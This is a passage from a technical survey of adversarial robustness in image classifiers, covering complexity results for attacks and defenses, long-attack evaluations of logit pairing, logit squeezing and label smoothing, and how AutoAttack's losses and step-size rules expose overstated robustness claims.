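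This works because distance is symmetric. Suppose an attacker changes a correctly labelled picture of a cat, $x$, into a picture $x'$ within ε of it that the network labels a dog. Then $x$ is also within ε of $x'$, so an exact attack on $x'$ is certain to find a differently labelled input, either $x$ or something closer, and the system flags $x'$. No attacker, with any amount of computation, can get an unflagged wrong label within ε of a correctly classified image.

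An attacker who may make larger changes, up to some $\varepsilon'>\varepsilon$, must find an input with a wrong label whose neighbours within $\varepsilon$ all share that label. This problem has the same form as the designer's, and Marro and Lombardi proved that it is also $\Sigma_2^p$-complete.

| Task | Question to answer | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a fixed network | Does any permitted input get a different label? | NP-complete |
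| Find robust parameters | Do any valid parameters leave no such input? | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Run Counter-Attack | Does any input within ε get a different label? | NP-hard |
| Fool Counter-Attack beyond ε | Does any permitted input get a wrong label that all its neighbours share? | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |

The defender must solve an NP-hard problem for every input. Marro and Lombardi's experiments with an exact solver used networks of at most about 80,000 parameters, and the whole process took roughly one processor-core hour per image and network. A defender could use a fast attack such as PGD instead. Every flag would still be correct, because the attack has found an adversarial example, but the defender would lose the guarantee, because PGD can miss such examples.

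Counter-Attack also flags unmodified images. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, 20 steps of PGD lowered accuracy by 41.5 percentage points. At least 41.5% of images therefore have a differently labelled neighbour within the perturbation budget, and Counter-Attack would flag all of them even without an attack. Because it turns possible errors into refusals, the method is useful only if the network is already robust.

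*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to expect such a drawback. Any detector that is robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier that is similarly robust at ε/2, although running the classifier would take an impractical amount of computation. Tramèr applied this result to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. The argument does not apply to the signature construction, because undetected errors exist there but efficient attackers fail to find them.

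The reversal in complexity classes does not determine how much computation an attack actually takes. Marro and Lombardi expect Counter-Attack to be easy to fool in practice when ε′ is much larger than ε.

### Worst cases and trained networks

If NP-complete problems have no fast algorithm, then no fast attack succeeds on every network that has an adversarial example, but a fast attack could still succeed on every network trained so far. The hard cases in Marro and Lombardi's proof are networks designed to encode difficult formulas, and there is no reason to expect training on photographs to produce one. Marro and Lombardi say that they chose networks without regard to how likely they are in practice, and that results about typical cases would need assumptions about the training data and would be very hard to prove.

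Attacks on trained networks usually succeed quickly, as Dong and colleagues' 20-step attack did on an undefended network. Ordinary attacks also did well in Marro and Lombardi's own measurements, coming within about 2% to 5% of the smallest distance that fools their small networks.

Cryptographers learned early that worst-case hardness is not enough. In 1978, Merkle and Hellman published an encryption scheme based on the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete. But the scheme used only knapsacks with a hidden structure, and within a few years Shamir found a fast way to solve those. A secure scheme has to be hard to break for nearly every key its users generate, so cryptographers rely on problems that seem hard on average and that many people have tried to solve. Even then, hardness is an assumption that can fail. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately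 found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

When an attack on a neural network fails, it is difficult even to tell whether computational hardness stopped it. If a network withstands PGD, its designer doesn't know whether adversarial examples are absent, hard for any attacker to find, or hard to find only with PGD, as with the rounding defense in the toy example. Cryptographers can rule out the first possibility because they know that a valid forgery exists.

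Verifiers can separate these cases on small networks. On the first MNIST network that Zhang and colleagues examined, the initial attacks and the verifier left 47 images undecided. An attacker with unlimited computation could have broken at most 47 more images than those attacks did, or about half a percent of the images the network classified correctly. On the MNIST network trained to be easy to certify, PGD missed adversarial examples for far more images, but the exact solver found them, so that gap came from the limits of PGD. Neither network shows the large and lasting gap that a defense based on hardness would need.

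### When hardness hinders the defender

Hardness can also prevent a designer from finding a robust classifier even when one exists. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why all known classifiers are vulnerable. There may be no robust classifier, learning one may take too much data, learning one may take too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet. They argue against the explanation based on data and prove that the one based on computation is possible.

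In the argument about data, a designer tries every candidate classifier and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors under attack on the training examples. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Going from $2^{100}$ candidates to $2^{200}$ only doubles the data needed, but it multiplies the time needed to try them all by $2^{100}$. A designer may therefore have enough data to identify a robust classifier but too little computation to find it.

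For the third reason, Bubeck and colleagues construct a task with two classes of points in a high-dimensional space. A simple linear rule separates the classes but is easy to fool. A robust rule also exists, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify it. The robust rule depends on a few randomly chosen directions along which the two classes lie far apart. These directions are very hard to detect because the data are built to closely match a standard bell-shaped distribution in many kinds of averages.

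The proof covers learners that use the data only through approximate averages, as gradient descent and most other common training methods do. The number of averages such a learner needs grows exponentially with the dimension, even if each one is extremely precise. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), replaced this restriction on the learner with a standard cryptographic assumption. The robust classifier in its new task tolerates changes about as large as the inputs, but under that assumption no efficient algorithm can learn it.

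Garg and colleagues combined a task of this kind with their signatures, producing a task in which limits on computation hurt both the designer and the attacker. Every classifier that an efficient designer can learn is vulnerable to unbounded attackers, but a classifier exists that withstands efficient attackers.

Later work measures the computation of both attacker and defender. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024), the attacker has no perturbation budget and may send any inputs that the defender can't tell apart from ordinary ones, while the defender may flag a suspicious batch. The paper proves that every learnable classification task has at least one of three things: a defense, a transferable attack that fools every defender with limited computation, or a watermark, hidden behaviour that the model's owner can use to prove ownership. *Does More Compute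 Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) shows that the third option isn't needed when one side has roughly the square of the other's computation. Each task then has either a defense that beats all weaker attackers or an attack that beats all weaker defenders.

The proof treats attack and defense as a game in which each side picks a small program. One side always has a random mixture of programs that does well against every opponent. Approximating that mixture well takes roughly as many programs as each program has basic operations, so the total size is about the square of the opponent's.

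In one example, encryption protects the attacker. Each input contains a public encryption key, an unencrypted bit and an encrypted bit, and the correct label is the value of the encrypted bit. In ordinary inputs the two bits match, so a classifier soon learns to read the unencrypted one. The attacker instead chooses the two bits independently at random. A defender who can't break the encryption then gets the label wrong half the time and can't tell that anything is unusual.

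Głuch and colleagues draw a rule of thumb from the 2024 theorem that a defender with about $T^2$ computation can build a defense against an attacker with computation $T$, if such a defense exists. Taken literally, the rule calls for $10^{24}$ operations, or about 800 years on the GPU assumed earlier, to defend against an attacker who uses a trillion operations, which take that GPU a fortieth of a second. The rule gives a sufficient amount, so some tasks may need far less. But the imbalance is the reverse of the one in cryptography, where a longer key adds far more work for the attacker than for the defender.

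The 2025 paper also offers some support for defenses that, like Counter-Attack, compute after the input arrives. Gluch and colleagues construct a task in which each valid answer must take a long calculation further than the question did. The attacker feeds a fixed model's answers back to it as new questions, using encryption to hide how far the calculation has gone. Eventually a question requires more steps than the designer computed during training, and the model fails. A defender who can use roughly the square root of the training computation on each batch of questions continues the calculation and answers correctly. The proof depends on several strong cryptographic assumptions, and this defender runs a separate calculation without using the trained model, so the result doesn't directly cover a language model that reasons for longer.

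## Whether surviving a short attack shows robustness

An attack may fail only because it stopped too soon. Logit pairing, a group of defenses from 2018, is a good test case. Its designers used attacks of at most 40 steps from one starting point. Other researchers then ran far longer attacks on both these defenses and adversarially trained networks, so the effect of extra computation on each can be compared.

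### How logit pairing works

A classifier's last layer gives each possible label a score, called a logit. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, so logits of 4, 1 and 1 become about 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed three defenses that add a penalty on the logits during training:

- **Adversarial logit pairing** penalises the difference between the logits of a training image and those of an attacked version of it.
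- **Clean logit pairing** penalises the difference between the logits of two unaltered images picked at random, which usually belong to different classes.
- **Logit squeezing** penalises large logits.

For adversarial logit pairing, the network minimises

$$J(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|f(x_i)-f(\tilde x_i)\big\|^2,$$

where $J$ is the usual adversarial training loss, $f$ gives the logits, $\tilde x_i$ is the attacked version of image $x_i$ and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network that an attacked picture of a cat still shows a cat. The extra term also teaches it that the attacked picture resembles that particular original.

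Clean logit pairing began as a control experiment, and Kannan and colleagues were surprised by how well it worked. Like logit squeezing, it needs no attacked images, so training takes little longer than usual, whereas adversarial training with $k$ attack steps takes roughly $k$ times as long. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing both worked best with random noise added to the training images.

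### The claim and the attack behind it

Kannan and colleagues stated a white-box threat model with an $\ell_\infty$ budget. They set no limit on the attacker's computation, so the dispute over whether a threat model can limit the number of attack steps doesn't arise, and a longer attack that succeeds within the budget counts against the defense.

Kannan and colleagues tested adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Under the strongest attack they tried, it classified 27.9% of images correctly, compared with 3.9% for their own version of adversarial training and 1.5% for the best earlier defense. They used only targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong label, because an untargeted attack can succeed merely by confusing two similar breeds of dog.

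The attacks took at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each, so they could move a pixel by at most 20/255, but the permitted range is 32/255 wide. If the attack starts from a uniformly random point, a pixel has about a 38% chance of starting too far from a given limit to reach it, though an attack doesn't always need to push pixels to the limit.

On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, accuracy under 40 steps of PGD from one start was 96.4% for adversarial logit pairing, 93.2% for adversarial training and 86.4% for logit squeezing. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no proof that true robustness was close to these figures, and that someone might later develop attacks against their defenses.

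### Up to 1,000 steps on ImageNet

Later that year, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. They began with the evaluation code released with the network and raised the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100. This alone reduced accuracy significantly, although they give no figure for this test.

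They then wrote a standard PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, or until it stopped making progress. Under a targeted attack with perturbations of up to 16/255, the network classified 0.6% of images correctly, and the attack produced its chosen label 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

Engstrom and colleagues also tracked the loss at each step of the attack. The attack generally needed more steps on the network trained with adversarial logit pairing than on an ordinarily trained one, but accuracy ended near zero on both.

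In private correspondence, Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said their published figures came from different models, which they had not released and were still investigating. The 27.9% and the 0.6% are therefore results for different networks. The longer attack shows only that the released network is not robust, and the published figure remains untested.

Results from another released network make it harder to attribute the whole gap to a difference between models. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) tested a network that Kannan and colleagues had trained with adversarial logit pairing and then adapted to Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of the dataset. With the same weights, accuracy fell from 31.8% under ten steps of targeted PGD to 10.0% under 400 steps of twice the size, and to 3.6% when the longer attack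 had 100 starting points.

### Two million gradients on MNIST

Kannan and colleagues had not released any networks trained with clean logit pairing or logit squeezing, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own from the published description. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images with a budget of 0.3. The small steps change a pixel by 0.01 and the large ones by about 0.2, so moving a pixel from its original value to the limit takes 30 small steps or two large ones.

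| Training method | 40 small steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The longest attack computed two million gradients per image, 50,000 times as many as the shortest. It removed nearly all the measured accuracy of clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, but lowered the accuracy of adversarial training by only 7.2 percentage points.

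Changing the steps and adding restarts both lowered accuracy. On the network trained with logit squeezing, more and larger steps broke 45% of the images that had survived the short attack, and restarts broke 87% of the remaining images. For clean logit pairing, the shares were 53% and 86%. For adversarial training, they were only 3% and 5%. The size and number of steps changed together, so the table can't show how much each mattered.

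The squeezed network had 70.6% accuracy under the short attack, compared with 86.4% for the one Kannan and colleagues described. Their network might therefore have withstood the long attack somewhat better, but this 16-point difference is small compared with the squeezed network's 66-point drop from the short attack to the long one.

The remaining 5.0% is poor evidence of robustness on those images, since even 10,000 starts can miss very rare errors. The same doubt applies to the 88.0% for adversarial training, but that figure has independent support from proofs. Zhang and colleagues certified 83% of the digits that another adversarially trained MNIST network classified correctly.

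An attack that uses no gradients gave similar results. A single run of *Square Attack* with 20,000 queries reduced the same two networks' accuracy to 6.1% for clean logit pairing and 2.6% for logit squeezing. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept 88.25% accuracy after 50 such runs. This suggests that the two penalties had mostly made the gradients misleading, while adversarial training had removed many of the errors.

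A gradient-free attack can also get stuck. SPSA, the gradient-estimating method that Uesato and colleagues had used on PixelDefend, maximizes the same loss as PGD, so it can stop at the same low local maxima. When Mosbach and colleagues ran it once for 200 steps, the squeezed network kept 54.1% accuracy.

The contrast between the defenses was weaker on CIFAR-10. Mosbach and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual size, and extended the attack from ten steps with one start to 400 larger steps with 100 starts. Accuracy fell from 27.0% to 1.7% with logit squeezing and from 16.0% to 6.7% with adversarial training, so the short attack had ranked the two networks in the wrong order. An adversarially trained network can therefore also lose more than half its measured accuracy under a long attack, at least when the perturbation budget is large.

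### Peaks of different heights

Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss as they moved images in two random directions, to find out why the long attack worked so much better on some networks. For clean logit pairing and logit squeezing on MNIST, the loss surface was visibly distorted and could have many separate peaks. Engstrom and colleagues drew similar plots for ImageNet, using the gradient as one of the two directions. Around some images, the logit-paired network's loss was bumpier than an ordinary network's, and lower close to the image.

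Large steps can carry an attack across such bumps. In the one-pixel toy example, a step of 1.2 instead of 0.1 would take the stuck pixel from −0.5 to 0.7, which is on the slope that leads to the error.

Restarts help because the result of an attack can depend on where it starts. Mosbach and colleagues ran PGD from 10,000 starting points on single images and recorded the final loss of each run. With ten labels, a loss above $-\ln 0.1$, or about 2.3, guarantees an error, because the correct label then has a probability below 10% and some other label must have a higher one. For some images, PGD reached that level only from a good starting point, so an evaluator who stopped after one run would usually miss the error. By contrast, on each of the five images that Mądry and colleagues examined, all the runs ended at nearly the same loss.

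These plots can't establish whether a network is robust. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so it can change in 784 independent directions, and a plot covers only two. One network trained with adversarial logit pairing on MNIST kept 88.9% accuracy under the longest attack, even though its loss had a peak at the original image, which might be expected to mislead PGD.

### The robustness left in adversarial logit pairing

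Adversarial logit pairing held up much better than the two methods that use no attacked images. The next table gives accuracy for adversarial training with and without the pairing penalty, under the longest attacks that Mosbach and colleagues ran. The attacks and budgets differ between datasets, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Dataset | Share of attacked images in training | Without pairing | With pairing |
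|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| MNIST | 100% | 88.0% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 7.3% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50% | 9.4% | 13.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100% | 16.3% | 16.5% |

On all three datasets, pairing helped networks that trained partly on unaltered images but did little or nothing for those that trained only on attacked ones. This is probably because the penalty makes more use of the attacked images, which matters less when the network trains only on them. The differences on MNIST are too small to mean much, since 1.7 points is 17 images out of 1,000.

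The gains are also far smaller than the rise from 3.9% to 27.9% that Kannan and colleagues reported on ImageNet. Mosbach and colleagues did not settle whether the smaller gains were real or came from a distorted loss surface.

Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, defended the use of adversarial logit pairing on small images. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.03, they increased PGD from 20 steps to 1,000. Accuracy fell only from 48.5% to 48.3% with pairing and from 45.3% to 45.2% with adversarial training alone. Pairing's lead of about three points therefore looks real by this test.

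However, SPSA reduced pairing's lead over adversarial training to 0.7 points (46.1% versus 45.4%) on a sample of 1,000 images. Summers and Dinneen concluded that pairing probably masks gradients in a way that even 1,000 PGD steps can't detect, though they still saw a real gain. That lead is only seven images, so their evidence for the gain is thin. The result also shows that accuracy can stay level over 980 extra PGD steps while the attack still misses errors.

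They also explained how pairing resembles logit squeezing. Suppose every logit contains a common scale factor γ. For one logit of an image and its attacked version, the pairing penalty and its slope with respect to γ are

$$L=\tfrac12(\gamma\ell-\gamma\tilde\ell)^2,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\gamma}=\gamma(\ell-\tilde\ell)^2.$$

When γ is positive, the penalty never falls as γ increases, so training that reduces the penalty also shrinks γ and all the logits with it. In the reported experiments, logit pairing roughly halved the variance of the logits. Adding a plain penalty on large logits to adversarial training gave slightly more than half the improvement that pairing gave against a ten-step attack.

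### A defense of logit squeezing

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, argued that logit squeezing could replace adversarial training if designers combined a strong penalty with random noise. They began with an estimate of the smallest change that makes a network prefer a wrong label $k$ to the correct label $y$:

$$\varepsilon_L=\frac{z_y-z_k}{\|\nabla z_y-\nabla z_k\|_1}.$$

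The estimate divides the gap between the two logits by the total slope, which is how fast an attacker can close that gap. With a gap of 2 and a total slope of 100, the estimate is 0.02, or about 5/255. Dividing every logit by ten doesn't change the estimate, because the gap and the slope shrink by the same factor. Training for smaller logits therefore makes a network more robust only if it reduces the slope by a larger factor than the gap.

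Shafahi and colleagues found that this happened when they added noise to the training images. On MNIST, a squeezed network trained without noise had 0% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, and one trained with noise had 79.1%. But the estimate uses only the slopes at the original image and assumes they stay the same throughout the budget. A network can be flat near the image and steep further away. The estimate is then too high, and a short attack may make little progress.

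Shafahi and colleagues tested their main CIFAR-10 network with the standard budget of 8/255. The network kept 52.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. To check that their network wasn't misleading the attack, Shafahi and colleagues repeated the attack from more starting points. Accuracy levelled off at 49.9%, with no change between eight starts and nine.

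More steps had a larger effect. Using the Carlini-Wagner loss, which was slightly more effective at 20 steps, they measured:

| PGD steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 | 49.7% |
| 40 | 45.3% |
| 100 | 42.4% |
| 400 | 41.6% |
| 1,000 | 40.9% |

Shafahi and colleagues described this drop as slight, but it took their network from above to below the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which had kept about 45% accuracy under the strongest attacks in its public challenge. Shafahi and colleagues conceded that their network was less robust to strong white-box attacks, but argued that it had other advantages, including faster training, higher accuracy on unaltered images and better resistance to attacks transferred from other models.

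The levelling off at nine starts is weak evidence because nine starts would almost always miss an error that only one start in 1,000 reaches. Each start also seems to have run for only 20 steps, which was too few for this network, since the result for one start matches the 20-step figure. Shafahi and colleagues report no test that combines 1,000 steps with several restarts.

Their other checks leave the same gap. They plotted the loss around eight images and found no sign of distortion. They also removed the perturbation budget and confirmed that PGD could then reduce accuracy to zero. This result rules out completely useless gradients, but not gradients that mislead an attacker within the budget.

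Later tests of logit squeezing are inconclusive. In *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020) used Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with five restarts. The targeted version reduced the accuracy of squeezed CIFAR-10 networks to 0.0%. But those networks were trained without noise, and according to Shafahi and colleagues, squeezing doesn't work without it. When Kanai and colleagues added squeezing to adversarial training, accuracy rose from 46.1% to 47.4% on one type of network and fell from 51.6% to 51.4% on another.

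The network that Shafahi and colleagues trained with noise and strong logit squeezing therefore remains disputed. Its true robust accuracy is at most 40.9%, and could be close to that or close to zero.

### Equal computation, unequal damage

Label smoothing, which is closely related to logit squeezing, gives an even sharper contrast with adversarial training. It trains a network to be less certain by lowering the target for the correct label below 100%. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, used an extreme version on CIFAR-10, with a target of 19% for the correct label and 9% for each of the other nine.

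Under 20 steps of PGD, the smoothed network kept 74.8% accuracy and the adversarially trained network kept 51.2%. An attack that picks its starting points to produce varied logits, run with 20 restarts of 20 steps, reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to 0.15% and the adversarially trained network's to 49.1%.

The number of steps alone was a poor measure of the attack's strength. When Fu and colleagues increased the steps from 10 to 20, the smoothed network's accuracy rose from 64.0% to 74.8%, because they also halved the step size. Larger steps probably made it easier for the attack to leave a bad direction.

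Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, suggest how PGD can move in the wrong direction even when the gradients look normal. Many attacks increase the highest wrong logit minus the correct logit. In a one-pixel example, moving right makes the correct logit fall quickly at first, but never below the wrong one. Moving left makes the wrong logit rise, slowly at first, until it overtakes the correct one. The correct logit changes faster at the starting point, so the attack moves right and gets stuck at the limit of the budget. Extra steps would not help, but an attack that only raised the wrong logit would move left and succeed. Ma and colleagues name label smoothing as one of the main causes of this problem.

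The table compares defenses that use no attacked images with adversarial training, under the same increase in computation.

| Test | Gradients per image | Defense | Its accuracy | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosbach and colleagues, MNIST | 40 to 2 million | Logit squeezing | 70.6% to 5.0% | 95.2% to 88.0% |
| Mosbach and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10 to 40,000 | Logit squeezing | 27.0% to 1.7% | 16.0% to 6.7% |
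| Fu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 20 to about 400 | Label smoothing | 74.8% to 0.15% | 51.2% to 49.1% |
| Summers and Dinneen, CIFAR-10 | 20 to 1,000 | Label smoothing | 34.4% to 7.2% | 45.3% to 45.2% |

In each of the four tests, the defense lost a much larger share of its measured accuracy than adversarial training did. In two of them, it also scored higher than adversarial training under the short attack but lower under the long one, so a designer who used the short attack to choose between them would have picked the weaker network.

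### What would settle a disputed case

A short attack is still useful when it succeeds. Ten steps of PGD reduced ordinary CIFAR-10 networks to 0% accuracy, and a longer attack could not have lowered it further. A failed short attack indicates robustness only to the extent that there is evidence that short attacks find most of the errors in that kind of network. That evidence exists mainly for adversarially trained networks at the usual budgets.

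Kannan and colleagues did not release the weights of the network behind their 27.9% figure on ImageNet. If they had, others could have run 1,000 steps of PGD on that network to see whether the figure depended on stopping the attack after ten steps.

A useful next test of Shafahi and colleagues' squeezed network would combine the 1,000 steps with the nine starts. That takes 9,000 gradients per image, or about seven seconds at the GPU speed assumed earlier for this type of network, and about two hours for 1,000 images. Running the same attack on an adversarially trained network would show how much of any drop in accuracy comes from the attack being stronger in general. The evaluator should also try larger steps, targeted attacks and a gradient-free attack such as *Square Attack*, since adding steps and starts to a flawed attack may not fix the flaw.

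If accuracy fell close to zero, that would settle the dispute by showing that the network is not robust. Accuracy that stayed near 40% would strengthen the case for robustness, but only certificates could prove it, and they may be infeasible to compute for a network of this size.

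## Whether more computation or a better attack breaks defenses

When a defense withstands one attack but fails against a longer one, the two attacks usually differ in more than length. The attacks that broke logit pairing took larger steps as well as more of them, and other evaluators have also changed the loss or added a different kind of attack. The cause of the break matters for the threat model because a limit on computation excludes only attacks that need the extra computation. If a better loss or step size broke the defense, an attacker could have succeeded within the limit.

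### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Much of the evidence comes from AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed it as a minimum test for new defenses. AutoAttack uses the same settings for every defense, so it needs no tuning. Croce and Hein found that PGD can fail because of its fixed step size or its usual loss, and they replaced both.

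Their version, Auto-PGD, adjusts its step size as it runs. It starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of a pixel's permitted range, to explore widely before searching near the best point it has found. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. After each halving, it goes back to the best point so far. With a budget of 8/255, the first steps are 16/255 long, and they shrink to 8/255 at the first check unless at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss.

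Auto-PGD's checks come at fixed fractions of the run, so a longer run spends more steps exploring. Ordinary PGD doesn't use extra steps this way. Croce and Hein ran it for 1,000 steps at each of seven step sizes, with a momentum term that carries over part of the previous movement. Its loss usually levelled off after a few steps, and Auto-PGD reached a higher loss with the same number of steps.

The second change concerns the loss. PGD usually maximises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct label. Suppose a network's logits for three labels are 4, 1 and 0, and its designer multiplies them by 100. The network still picks the same label for every image, but the probability of the second label falls to about $10^{-130}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then exactly zero, and PGD stays where it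 started however many steps it takes.

Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), does not depend on the scale of the logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{w-c}{a_1-a_3}.$$

Here $c$ is the logit of the correct label, $w$ is the highest logit of any wrong label, and $a_1$ and $a_3$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. In the example, the loss is −0.75 both before and after the multiplication. The loss is positive only if a wrong label has the highest logit, whereas cross-entropy can be high even on an image that the network still classifies correctly. A targeted version compares the correct label with one chosen wrong label. AutoAttack runs it nine times, once for each of the nine wrong labels that score highest on the original image.

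Of the other two attacks, FAB (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest change that alters the label. It treats the boundary between two labels as flat near the current image, moves towards it and repeats. It succeeds if the smallest change it finds is within ε. The other, Square Attack, is the random search described earlier and uses no gradients.

The table counts the passes through the network for an image that survives all four attacks.

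| Attack | Runs and steps | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 1 × 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 9 × 100 | 900 | 900 |
| FAB, targeted | 9 × 100 | at least 900 | at least 900 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | | at least 6,900 | at least 1,900 |

This takes about three seconds per image on WRN-28-10 at the GPU speed assumed earlier. The longest attack on logit pairing computed roughly a thousand times as many gradients.

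### Forty-nine published networks

In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components from recent papers on defenses. Accuracy was below the published figure for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight of those. AutoAttack used about as much computation as the average original test, so a larger budget can't be the main reason for the lower figures overall, although some of the original tests used much less.

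For six of the 13 networks with large drops, 100 steps of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy were enough to lower accuracy more than 10 points below the published figure. The original tests of these six were weak, but the comparison doesn't show whether they had too few steps, a poor step size or some other flaw. For the other seven, the same 100 steps lowered accuracy less than one point below the published figure at best, and in six cases did worse than the original test. Targeted DLR lowered the accuracy of these seven by 11 to 37 points from the published figure.

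Two of those seven appear in the next table. Feature scattering, which Zhang and Wang proposed in 2019, is a form of adversarial training that builds its attacked images differently. The Max-Mahalanobis defense, which Pang and colleagues published in 2020, trains a network to place each class near its own fixed point and labels an image by the nearest one. For comparison, the table includes the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues and a 2019 network that Qin and colleagues trained to make the loss closer to linear around each image. All four are CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255.

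| Network | Published | Cross-entropy, 100 steps | DLR, 500 steps | Targeted DLR, 900 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.4% | 49.0% | 37.3% | 36.6% |
| Max-Mahalanobis | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.8% | 46.0% | 44.3% | 44.0% |
| Qin and colleagues | 52.8% | 55.7% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

Against feature scattering, attacks with 100 steps per run left 64.4% accuracy with cross-entropy and 37.3% with targeted DLR. The choice of loss explains only part of this 27-point gap, because targeted DLR had nine runs and cross-entropy had one. But the nine runs used only 900 gradients per image, so they would have shown the published accuracy to be too high even under a limit of 1,000.

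The evidence is clearer for the Max-Mahalanobis network. An attack using the cross-entropy loss found errors on about 4% of images, while one using the DLR loss and five times as many steps found errors on nearly all of them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked the same defense in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and traced the weakness of the cross-entropy attack to the network's logits. The largest logit was typically near 0 and the rest near −200, which makes the gradient of the cross-entropy almost vanish. Dividing the logits by a large constant helped the attack only a little. A loss that pulled the network's output towards the fixed point assigned to another class reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

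Croce and Hein also compared losses and step-size rules with equal computation, giving every attack 100 steps and five restarts on 43 networks. The table shows average accuracy and, for PGD, uses the version that most often did best.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, steps of ε/4 | 54.8% | 50.4% | 50.5% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.0% | 49.5% | 48.5% |

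Switching from cross-entropy to either the Carlini-Wagner loss or DLR lowered average accuracy by 4 to 6 points, and Auto-PGD's step-size control lowered it by another 1 or 2, both without extra steps. The effects varied widely between networks. On individual networks, the choice between the Carlini-Wagner loss and DLR alone could change accuracy by up to 21 points.

Combining the attacks added little. The full ensemble brought accuracy at most about two points below its best single attack on each of the 49 networks. Its advantage is that the evaluator doesn't have to know in advance which attack will work best. Targeted DLR usually did best on colour images, but Square Attack matched or beat the other three on all nine MNIST networks. On one of them, 100 steps with cross-entropy left 99.1% accuracy, targeted DLR left 94.2% and Square Attack left 90.9%.

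For another MNIST network, neither more computation nor a better attack could lower accuracy much further. AutoAttack reduced it to 94.0%, and the network's designers had already certified that no attack within the threat model could reduce it below 93.3%. A better attack could therefore make the network misclassify at most 64 more of the 10,000 test images.

### What extra steps bought

The network by Qin and colleagues was the only one for which AutoAttack did not find a lower accuracy than the published figure. They had reported 52.81% after running a variant of PGD for 200 steps from each of 180 starting points, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.84%, a difference of three images out of 10,000. Their test computed 36,000 gradients per image and took roughly eight to ten times as much computation as AutoAttack. Evaluators can evidently make up for a less efficient attack with more computation,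 at least on a network whose gradients are informative.

Tramèr and colleagues recorded the effect of each change they made to an attack on another defense, an ensemble of small ResNet-20 networks. Pang and colleagues, who designed the defense, had trained the networks to disagree about the wrong labels, hoping that no single change to an image would fool them all. They had tested it with ten attack steps of size ε/10 and reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01.

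| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps of ε/10 | 10 | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 10 | 26% |
| 50 steps | 50 | 20% |
| 250 steps | 250 | 10% |
| 250 steps, run three times | 750 | 7% |

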